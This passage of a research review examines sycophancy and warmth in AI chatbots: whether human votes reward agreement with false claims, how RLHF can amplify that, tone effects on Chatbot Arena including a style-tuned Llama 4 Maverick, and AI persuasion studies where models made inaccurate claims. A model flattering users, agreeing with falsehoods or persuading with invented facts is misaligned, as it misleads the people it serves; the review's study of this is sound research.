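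Forty-seven people consulted standard ChatGPT and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 for the sycophantic version. Participants' reported trust, on a five-point scale, fell by up to a point in the sycophantic group and rose in the standard group.

Half the participants never learned the correct answers, so they had no confirmed errors by which to judge the assistant. In that half, 16 people followed the sycophantic version throughout, yet 15 of them called its answers unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them.

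The researchers had exaggerated the agreement in this experiment, which made it unusually easy to notice, and some participants blamed the instructions they had been told to type in. An assistant that repeats a guess is also useless to someone who wants to know a date, but in a quarrel its approval can pass for an independent judgement. People therefore seem to penalise agreement when they want information and can see that they aren't getting any. The experiment doesn't show how they would vote if the agreement were subtler.

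### Different raters and different instructions

Those who think people do reward sycophancy can reply that the weakest result comes from Community Alignment, the least typical of the three datasets, which recruits raters across countries to study differences in values. Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of the three groups to everyday chatbot users, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers at least play the role of such users.

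Language doesn't explain why Community Alignment's margin is so small. Two-thirds of its comparisons are not in English, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis on the English examples alone, the margin was only +0.7. Nationality isn't a simple explanation either. Raters in the United States voted against agreement with contested claims that users made about themselves (−14.2) but for agreement with invalid factual claims (+10.1).

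The way the dataset was built may matter more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces it, explains that models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, so the researchers deliberately generated responses that differed. The responses can't have differed mainly in agreeableness, because this dataset has the most ties of the three. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and having to give a reason may make it harder to pick a response just because it is pleasant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these raters may have considered values more explicitly, while Chatbot Arena voters picked the answer they personally liked. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

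### How far to trust the grader

Another objection is that a language model decided which claims were valid and which responses were agreeable. To check the model, the researchers had three people judge 299 responses for inappropriate agreement, discuss the cases on which they differed and take the majority verdict. The model matched that verdict 92% of the time. On a separate set of 99 examples, it matched expert labels 93% of the time. In all 24 of its errors on the first set, the model flagged agreement that the people considered acceptable.

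Those checks tested the flag, but the main margins depend on the seven-step score, which is less reliable. Many of the errors on the second set were between neighbouring steps, such as implicit and explicit validation, and an error of one step is enough to turn a tie into a win. The researchers also regraded many of the pairs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 to 0.41).

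The three graders agreed more closely on the totals than on individual verdicts. The margin was positive with every grader in all three datasets, ranging from +7.1 to +10.6 in HH-RLHF, from +8.6 to +10.2 in Chatbot Arena and from +1.5 to +3.4 in Community Alignment.

The measured size of the preference could still be wrong. Random grading errors would make it look smaller than it is. If a grader reversed one in five real differences, a true win rate of 65% would appear as 59%. Shared misconceptions would distort the split between deserved and undeserved agreement. If the grader labels a popular myth as valid, votes for responses that repeat it will count as deserved agreement.

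### Whether training magnifies a small margin

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a weak preference in the votes into a strong tendency in the model. Developers usually train an assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original model's probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward responses, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

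Suppose, for simplicity, that every response that agrees earns d more than every response that corrects the user. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

A win rate of 59% corresponds to a d of about 0.36. If the original model agrees half the time, the trained model agrees 59% of the time when β is 1, 86% when β is 5 and 97% when β is 10. Community Alignment's preference is smaller, with a d of about 0.10, but a β of 10 still raises agreement to 73%.

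Real rewards vary from response to response. Shapira and colleagues show that, in general, training makes a behaviour more common if, among the responses the original model would give, those that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(βr). Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false claims. In their experiments, they also found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that the assistant's behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried.

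What matters for sycophancy is the reward on prompts where the user is wrong. If a reward model learned the preferences in the table exactly, Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims would make an assistant more sycophantic, and Community Alignment's would make it slightly less so. But a reward model may not learn to tell valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that votes for deserved agreement could teach it a cruder rule, that agreement is good in general. They trained no models on these votes, so their study can't show how often that happens. (Their other two experiments concern judges' instructions and user profiles.)

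Measurements of real models suggest that training on preferences often amplifies sycophancy only modestly. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. One of the largest later increases came from a stage that rewards answers a program can check, which made OLMo 3 side with users' opinions 11.7 percentage points more often.

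Human votes may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, preferred responses in the training data activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did. Many of the example answers came from larger models already trained on preferences, which could have passed on the influence of earlier votes. All three models learned from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, and optimising hard against one may have a larger effect.

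## Warm tone and emotional argument with human raters

If a chatbot has to tell the umbrella seller that her sales won't cover the rent, she might prefer one that is cheerful and kind about it to one that just does the sum. Most of the evidence on tone comes from votes and ratings, while most of the evidence on emotional argument, such as an appeal to regret, comes from persuasion experiments, which measure a different outcome.

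### Tone and votes on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, published an analysis of how a chatbot's tone relates to visitors' votes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and put the chatbot's tone into one of five categories:

- very positive: extremely enthusiastic, very cheerful
- positive: friendly, supportive
- neutral: calm, factual
- negative: slightly dismissive, mildly critical
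- very negative: angry, sarcastic, strongly dismissive

Gemini's instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a kind answer about a bereavement could still count as positive.

| Tone | Opponent's tone | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

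Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative, even to angry or sarcastic replies. Arena suggests that many of the votes for angry or sarcastic replies came from people who had typed something like "Roast me", which a polite answer fails to do. Voters may therefore have been rewarding a tone that suited the prompt, and a flat, factual tone apparently did not suit many prompts.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while agreeable replies on the same site beat less agreeable ones 59% of the time, so enthusiasm seems to be a stronger cue than agreement. But the 64% isn't adjusted for other differences between the replies, and enthusiastic ones may also be longer, better laid out or written by better models.

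To separate these influences, Arena used a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had developed for length and formatting. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Here a and b are the two models' scores, each z is the difference between the two responses on one feature of style, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The γ terms account for style's effect on the votes, so the scores estimate how the models would rank if their responses were equal in style. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most, well ahead of headings, bold text and lists.

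Arena added the number of emojis and the five categories of tone to a formula that also controlled for length and formatting. Grok-3 from xAI and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Because the formula controlled for all these features together, the effect of tone alone on each model's rank can't be separated out.

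Arena also ran the regression with only emojis and tone, and positive tone kept a strong advantage. This check is weaker than it may appear because it leaves out headings and lists. If cheerful replies also tend to have more of these, the estimated effect of tone will include some of the effect of formatting.

Even the full formula can't prove that tone caused the votes, because nobody assigned the tones at random. Arena warns that positive replies may just be better. A chatbot that can answer a question fully may sound confident and friendly, while one that refuses may sound dismissive, and voters would reject the refusal in any tone. Li and colleagues point out that explaining each step in a solution makes an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length can also remove some real quality from the score.

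An experiment avoids these problems by giving the same advice in different tones. The *Science* study of sycophancy did this and found no clear effect of tone on ratings, which is evidence against a large effect on votes. But each participant read only one reply, and a dry answer may seem worse when read beside a cheerful one.

### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for public download on 5 April 2025. At about the same time, visitors to Chatbot Arena were voting on an experimental version, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. The Arena team later published the experimental version's responses. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the public version and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which response in each pair showed more of various traits.

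Their measure, "strength", is essentially the win–loss margin written as a fraction, with the Arena version in place of the preferred response.

| Trait | Arena version compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| Verbose | +0.97 |
| Uses bold and italics | +0.96 |
| Enthusiastic | +0.95 |
| Actively engages with the user | +0.95 |
| Uses personal pronouns | +0.94 |
| Formal | −0.37 |
| Concise | −0.75 |

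A value of +0.95 means that the Arena version was more enthusiastic than the other version in at least 95% of pairs. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation in wording.

Findeis and colleagues applied the same measure to people's votes in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected in the summer of 2024. The traits most strongly associated with winning were structured formatting (+0.17), verbosity (+0.16), factual correctness (+0.11), more examples and confident statements (both +0.10). Enthusiasm was not among the top five. Evasive replies and refusals tended to lose. For comparison, the margin for agreement in Chatbot Arena was 8.6 points (+0.086), though that figure comes from a different study and sample.

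The experimental Maverick's answers were therefore nearly always longer and more heavily formatted, the two traits most closely associated with votes. It was also enthusiastic, which Arena's analysis linked to winning. Its fall in the adjusted ranking suggests that its style had helped it. A developer trying to win votes might well produce a model like this, but the evidence doesn't show what Meta intended. It also doesn't show whether the enthusiasm won any votes, because it came with longer answers and heavier formatting. The comparison between the two versions contains only Gemini's judgements about their traits, not votes.

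Findeis and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations that focus on controversial topics and questions of value. Like Chatbot Arena voters, its raters preferred long, confident and correct answers, but they favoured polite language and disliked a casual manner. A chatbot tuned to sound excited for Chatbot Arena could easily annoy someone who asks it about abortion or immigration.

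### Ratings of empathic replies

People also rate warmth directly, by scoring how empathic a reply is. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models wrote some, freelancers with a background in psychology wrote the rest, and other people rated the replies.

| Writer | Average empathy rating | Average length in words |
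|---|---|---|
| People | 3.71 | 234 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.14 | 147 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.20 | 166 |

The models also scored higher for appropriateness. Length doesn't explain the result, since two of the three models wrote much shorter replies than the people did. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, a model's reply would outscore a person's about 61% of the time. Other researchers have found the same thing many times, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured the models.

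The researchers labeled ten tactics in the replies, such as paraphrasing the person's situation, validating their feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. The models paraphrased in at least 97% of replies and validated feelings in at least 90%. They seldom asked questions, and they never disclosed an experience of their own, while 17% of the human replies included one.

The models also used the tactics in much the same order. A reply may open with sympathy. It then uses some combination of paraphrase and validation, and may add encouragement. Next it gives advice and information tied to the person's situation, and it may alternate between comfort and advice until it ends. Such a reply to the umbrella seller might read: "You're thinking of leaving a steady job for a shop of your own, and it's natural to feel nervous. You can do this. Start by listing your monthly costs."

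This template fitted between 83% and 90% of the models' replies but only 40% of the human ones. The researchers had built the template from those same replies, so they tested it again on three newer models and 1,000 more posts. It fitted 60% to 83% of the new models' replies, compared with 6% of popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

The researchers suggest that models do well because they have learned a template that people like. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A test would compare replies that follow the template with equally good replies that don't, preferably by the same writer. The raters were also third parties. People who regularly confide in a chatbot may find it less touching to have their feelings paraphrased, and the researchers expect the pattern to become noticeable with repeated use.

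A preference for replies from models over replies from people doesn't mean that warmth decides votes between two models. If both replies open by acknowledging the user's feelings, neither gains an advantage from it. This may help to explain why, in the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues analysed, emotional validation was only five percentage points more common in preferred than in rejected responses to advice questions. People also rate a reply as less empathic when they learn that an AI wrote it, but voters on Chatbot Arena know that both replies come from AIs.

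Raters who gave replies high scores for empathy may have been rewarding agreement as well as warmth. The validation category includes statements such as "You're not overreacting", which takes the person's side on a question that a stranger often can't settle.

### Being persuaded is a different outcome

A persuasion experiment records whether people's opinions or actions change, which a preference comparison does not. The umbrella seller might vote for the sympathetic reply and then open the shop exactly as she had planned. The reply with the arithmetic might lose her vote but still make her think twice about the lease. Agreeing with people can do well in a preference comparison, but it can't persuade them of something they already believe.

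*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments so far. Its three studies included 76,977 adults in Britain, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The model argued for a position chosen in advance, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

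Each model followed one of eight randomly assigned instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to connect the position to the person's moral values, to draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or to offer plenty of facts and evidence.

The instruction to give information moved opinion by 10.6 points, more than storytelling or any other strategy, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and the appeal to moral values both did worse than no strategy. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

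A factual argument here means one that makes checkable claims, whether or not they are true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. People also seemed unable to tell when claims were false. In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so a rater who distrusts emotional language can still be persuaded by an invented statistic.

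### Facts against feelings

An instruction to tell stories doesn't stop a model from citing facts as well, so differences between instructions reveal only part of what each ingredient does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed ingredients one at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model then tried to talk them out of it. The researchers varied the conversation in several ways:

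- They told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the model to inform people and not to persuade them.
- They told it to be brief, which halved the length of its replies.

None of these changes made much difference. Belief fell substantially less only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, though it could still say the theory was false. Across the two studies (2,193 participants in total), larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

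Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a general advantage for facts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested the information instruction from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues with 19,145 people on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, it was no better than a plain instruction to persuade. In the first of two experiments, the information instruction raised support for the immigration policy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain instruction.

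Results varied widely between models around the average. In the second experiment, the information instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen, Kalla and Le also question experiments that forbid a model to use facts, because the restriction may make it worse at arguing in general. That objection applies to the condition in which Costello and colleagues took the evidence away.

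These results don't show that feelings persuade better than facts, because models given the plain instruction combined evidence with appeals to fairness and other values. When Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies, the use of sources and numbers had no relation to how far people's views moved. Suggestions for action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relation. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person has already been persuaded, so the ratings can't show whether the suggestion or the change of view came first.

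Studies of human persuaders also found no advantage for emotional argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and asked them how they had tried to persuade. In 71% of the conversations, the persuaders had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that the emotional content of messages had no significant effect on persuasion.

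### When people have to act

Emotional argument does better when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The second of the two studies had 9,950 participants, and each model used one of eight strategies. One strategy aimed to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images. Another asked people to imagine how they would feel if they didn't act, much like the line about regret in the reply to the umbrella seller.

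Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Both emotional strategies raised it somewhat more, but neither by more than the 20.6 points gained by leading people through a series of small commitments. Combining all the strategies worked best, at 23.7 points. These differences are small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all, so they are weak evidence for the effect of emotion in particular.

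It is better evidence that an appeal's effect on opinions can differ from its effect on actions. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support for a petition had no significant correlation with the effect on signing it (0.18), and the same was true across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study (0.05). With so few data points, the tests could have missed a moderate correlation. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The umbrella seller already believes in her shop, so an appeal to regret would only have to get her to sign the lease.

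### Enjoying the conversation

Participants in these experiments never chose between two replies, so the results don't measure how often people would vote for an emotional argument. Some of the experiments did collect participants' opinions of the conversation. In one condition, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the human debaters' speed and message length, about 55 words per message instead of 294. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its advantage over the debaters.

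The shorter messages lowered both the perceived strength of the AI's arguments and people's sense of having learned something by about 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also lowered enjoyment by 6.4 points and the feeling of being understood by 6.8, but made the AI seem 7.5 points more human. Persuasion and enjoyment are separate, but they don't always conflict. People apparently liked talking to an AI that gave them plenty of information, even though it was trying to change their minds. This fits the preference for long and confident answers on Chatbot Arena.

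### Asking a model what will persuade

A model judge's rating of a reply's persuasiveness is only useful if it predicts whether the reply persuades real people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the part of the poster, read the replies one at a time, and decided whether each had changed their view.

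The models did little better than chance. Their agreement with the real authors, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had worked, the models were right between 54% and 59% of the time. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the authors, so adding more models to the panel would not have helped much.

The widest gap was on replies that relied on emotion alone. These had persuaded 42% of the authors, but the models accepted only 24% of these replies on average. Such replies made up 1% of the data, or about 60, so the figure for people could be off by about 12 points either way. The 42% is also below the 50% average the researchers built into the sample, so people found purely emotional replies less convincing than most, and the models seem to have found them even less so.

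Replies that combined emotion with reasoning and an appeal to experience or authority were the most successful with people, at 57%, and the models accepted even more of them, at 66%. When the researchers asked the models to predict the author's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to convince, and purely emotional replies remained the least successful.

Training a reward model on changes of opinion, rather than on votes, seems to help it pick persuasive replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far each would move the person's opinion. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. With open models that had received only basic chat training, its choices increased persuasion by 2.3 points, about as much as the instruction to give information did. With commercial models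 the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

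## The view that model judges care less about warmth than people do

According to this view, model judges give warm and lively replies less credit than people do. The umbrella seller may vote for a cheerful reply because it makes her feel better about her plan, while a model judge has no plan of its own and is usually instructed to look for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. If so, a chatbot trained on model judges' verdicts would be drier than one trained on human votes.

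Separate findings about people and models give this view some support. Human voters on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer cheerful replies to neutral ones, and the models that Chen, Chen and Li tested accepted purely emotional arguments less often than people had. *Can You Trick the Grader?* reports that praise or pity aimed at a model judge has only small effects on its scores, weaker than those of other persuasive language. But a proper test of the view needs verdicts from people and models on the same responses.

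### One hidden score and a gap for each feature

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six model judges with human raters. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge start from the same hidden score for quality, and estimates how far the judge departs from that score for each feature of a response.

Take two responses, A and B, and let h stand for how strongly people prefer A. Bridge uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that leaves room for ties:

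P(people vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h − c₂))

P(people vote for B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁ − h))

The cutoff c₁ is lower than c₂, and whatever probability remains goes to a tie. The judge's verdicts follow the same formulas, but with different cutoffs and with a score j in place of h:

j = βh + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is how far A exceeds B on some feature, such as length, in standard deviations. β converts people's scale into the judge's, and each weight γ is the gap between how much the judge and people favor that feature. A γ of zero means they favor it equally. If γ is negative, the judge favors the feature less than people do, though it may still favor it to some degree.

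When raters score single responses instead of comparing two, h is the quality of the response, each x is how much of one feature the response has, and there are more cutoffs.

Nobody can observe h, so the researchers work backwards from the judge:

1. They find how likely the judge is to give each verdict. For three GPT models, they read the probabilities from the model's output. They asked the other three judges to reason and answer 50 times, and counted the verdicts.
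2. They calculate the value of j that best fits those probabilities.
3. They rearrange the formula to get h = (j − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β, and choose the β, weights and cutoffs that make people's actual verdicts most likely.
4. They compare each weight with its standard error to test whether it differs from zero. Testing dozens of features would produce some gaps by chance, so they apply a stricter threshold than usual.

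The researchers started with 47 features. Programs measured simple ones, such as the number of words or question marks, and GPT-4o-mini rated others, such as coherence and creativity. The researchers then merged features that rose and fell together, which left 31 for one dataset and 37 for the other. The same fit can correct a judge's scores to match people's more closely.

### Results for six judges

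The first dataset, BigGen Bench, contains about 2,780 responses that people scored on five levels using detailed rubrics. The second is a sample of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with a visitor's vote between two responses. Two of the six judges, Selene and Prometheus, were built for evaluation, and the other four are general models. All six date from 2025 or earlier.

The table gives the weights for three measures of sentiment on BigGen Bench, and for creativity or engagement on Chatbot Arena.

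| Judge | Share of positive words | Rated tone | Balance of positive and negative words | Creativity or engagement (Chatbot Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.31 | +0.24 | +0.27 | −1.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.08 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.22 | +0.11 | +0.16 | −1.10 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.13 | −0.78 |
| Prometheus 2 | −0.21 | +0.10 | +0.19 | −0.77 |

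The first and last columns support the view. Every judge gave positive words less credit than people did, and the gap was significant at the 5% level for all but GPT-4.1, for which it was significant only at the 10% level. Among responses that people rated equally, one standard deviation more positive words lowered the odds of the judge's score exceeding any given level by 11% for GPT-4.1 and 27% for GPT-4.1-nano.

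The gaps on Chatbot Arena are larger, and all six are significant. Suppose people would split evenly between two replies, one of which scores a standard deviation higher on creativity and engagement. If ties are excluded, the weights imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the higher-scoring reply 42% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano only 22%.

GPT-4.1-nano's scores may just be more extreme, so that difference doesn't show that it is more biased than GPT-4.1. Each judge's weights are on its own scale, and GPT-4.1-nano's weights for length and bold text are also three to four times as large as GPT-4.1's.

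Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that visitors to Chatbot Arena often come to play with the models, while nobody had told the judges to value creativity. The second part of that explanation doesn't fit Llama, Selene and Prometheus, which undervalued creativity even though their prompt asked them to consider creativity and novelty "when needed".

### Positive words, warm tone and lively writing

Of these measures, rated tone is the closest to warmth, though none is quite the same. GPT-4o-mini scored the emotional tone of each response from 0 to 5. The share of positive words comes from VADER, a program that looks words up in a list, so a product description that promises "great value" and "strong security" would score well without being warm. Creativity means original ideas and engagement means holding the reader's attention, so a good ghost story could have plenty of both and no warmth.

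On that measure, however, the judges tend to reward warmth more than people do. All six weights for tone on BigGen Bench are positive, and so are all six for the balance of positive and negative words, which also comes from VADER. Only four of these twelve weights are significant, but the weights still matter together because the three measures overlap. Each weight describes a change in one measure while the others stay the same, whereas a friendlier response will usually score higher on all three. Adding the three weights for each judge gives totals between +0.04 and +0.20, so a response that was one standard deviation higher on every measure would gain slightly more with the judges than with people.

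Chatbot Arena offers even less support for the view. All three measures of warmth have positive weights for all six judges, and the weights for rated tone run from +0.14 to +0.57. None of the weights is significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, tone would be significant at the 5% level for four judges. If people value warmth more than models do, the gap should be easiest to find in Chatbot Arena, because its voters were reading replies to their own messages, while BigGen Bench's raters were scoring replies against a rubric.

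The researchers also split the Chatbot Arena prompts into technical and non-technical ones. They found no significant gaps between people and model judges on technical prompts, and they suggest that the two differ mainly on subjective questions.

But the split also left much less data, and the estimates did not fall to zero. GPT-4.1's weight for creativity or engagement was −0.27 on technical prompts and −0.33 on the rest, and GPT-4.1-nano's hardly changed. Two judges' weights shrank by more than half, Llama's from −1.64 to −0.62 and Prometheus's from −1.07 to −0.48. Separately, the researchers reran the analysis on a random half of the Chatbot Arena data and detected only 46% of the gaps they had found in the whole. Gaps would be expected to lose significance after a split even if they were the same on both kinds of prompt.

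### Gaps that random error could create

Bridge has no term for a judge's random mistakes, so it could underestimate how much the judge favors a feature. For example, a judge might give lively writing the same weight as people do but often misjudge quality. Its scores would then predict human votes poorly. Because people like lively responses, knowing which response was livelier would improve the prediction, and Bridge would record that improvement as a negative weight on liveliness.

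One pattern in the Chatbot Arena results fits this explanation. For all six judges, the weights for length and for creativity or engagement are negative, and the second is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the first. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similarity between judges to similar training. But random error would produce it too, because the weights would then mostly reflect what people like, which doesn't depend on the judge being tested. Random error can't easily explain the positive weights for bold text, since people on Chatbot Arena tend to reward formatting. At least some of the gaps are therefore probably real.

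The researchers tested whether Bridge could find a bias they had planted. They used one set of GPT-4o-mini's scores in place of human ratings, then lowered the judge's scores for responses with bold or italic text, headings or lists. The method recovered each change exactly. It did less well when they instead told the judge to mark down headings. The weight for headings fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the weight for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The judge may have applied the instruction to lists as well. Either way, a weight doesn't reliably identify the feature behind a judge's choice.

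The researchers acknowledge a further limit. They compared existing responses and did not rewrite any to be warmer, so the weights describe associations.

### Formal language and the weight of empathy

A simpler comparison gives the view some support. Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs of replies. On their measure of how closely a trait goes with winning, formal language scored between +0.10 and +0.13 for the people and +0.17 for the model. GPT-4-Turbo also scored highest on verbosity, at +0.38 compared with +0.30 to +0.37, so it may just have applied its preferences more consistently. Even so, its formality score was 45% of its verbosity score, compared with about a third for the people. A judge that favours formality will probably mark down some friendly replies, although a formal reply can also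 be kind.

Using Bridge, Maia Polo and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo valued length less than people did. The same comparison complicates that finding. Unlike the simpler measure, which controls for no other features, Bridge holds dozens constant, and that difference is enough to reverse the direction of a gap.

Model judges also differ from one another more than Bridge's results suggest. *JudgeProfile* estimated how much weight each of 19 judges gave to different attributes when choosing a winner. The average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61, although each judge's weights were very stable when the researchers split the data. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Whether model judges undervalue warmth may therefore depend on the model.

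### Agreement about what counts as empathy

In several newer studies, people and models score the empathy of the same replies. These scores don't measure which reply a rater prefers, and both people and model judges can rate one reply as more empathetic but prefer another. In a small part of *JudgeProfile*, seven people compared responses in 21 cases on which models had disagreed. Their pairwise agreement was 92.8% on judgements about attributes, but only 57.6% on which response won.

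Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, built pairs of replies that differ mainly in empathy. In one example, a user who is moving house has packed all the cutlery and can't eat a takeaway. Both replies suggest using chopsticks, asking a neighbour or going to a shop. One also says that the user's frustration is understandable and tells them not to be too hard on themselves, while the other says that these things happen to everyone. GPT-4o wrote both versions, which were similar in length and content. GPT-4o-mini wrote a third version that was short and neutral.

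People rated replies individually from 1 to 5, and nobody saw two versions of the same case. The researchers took the median rating of each reply and checked whether two model judges ranked the replies in the same order as those medians.

| Pair | GPT-4o agreed with people | Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic and plain, everyday problems | 50% | 55% |
| Empathetic and plain, questions with a correct answer | 71% | 70% |
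| Empathetic and plain, all | 57% | 60% |
| Empathetic and short neutral, all | 99% | 100% |

The model judges recognised empathy almost perfectly when the other reply was a curt sentence or two. When the replies were matched, the judges often ranked them differently from people, especially on the everyday problems where empathy matters most. Shi and colleagues think that general models rely on other cues, such as fluency and politeness, when the difference in empathy is small.

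The figures may also be low because the researchers counted a judge as wrong when it gave both replies almost the same score. The models they had trained specifically to measure empathy did no better than 61% on the matched pairs. If people saw little difference between many of the replies, no judge could have scored much higher. The study also doesn't report which way the judges erred, so it can't show that they saw less warmth than people did.

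*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compared English and Ukrainian replies to people in distress and found weak agreement. Three chatbots answered 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension in both languages. A jury of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the replies, and a native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English scored a random sample of 300. To score high on empathy, a reply had to recognise the user's emotional state and respond suitably without relying on clichés.

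The correlation between the jury's empathy scores and the human rater's was 0.198. This is statistically significant, but one set of scores accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The jury's scores were also higher by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

The model jury scored empathy higher than the human rater did, mainly in Ukrainian. Averaged over the three chatbots, the human rater gave 3.43 in English and 2.95 in Ukrainian, while the jury gave 3.56 and 3.45. The rater found Llama's Ukrainian replies much less empathetic than its English ones (2.58 compared with 3.70), but the jury's scores differed much less (3.38 and 3.62). Chorna suggests that the jury rewarded basic vocabulary that suited the emotion, even where a native speaker would hear stock phrases. If so, warm wording raised the models' scores more than the person's, which is the opposite of what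 the view predicts. With only one human rater, though, the result could partly reflect that person's taste. General leniency would also make no difference in a preference comparison, because it raises the scores of both replies equally.

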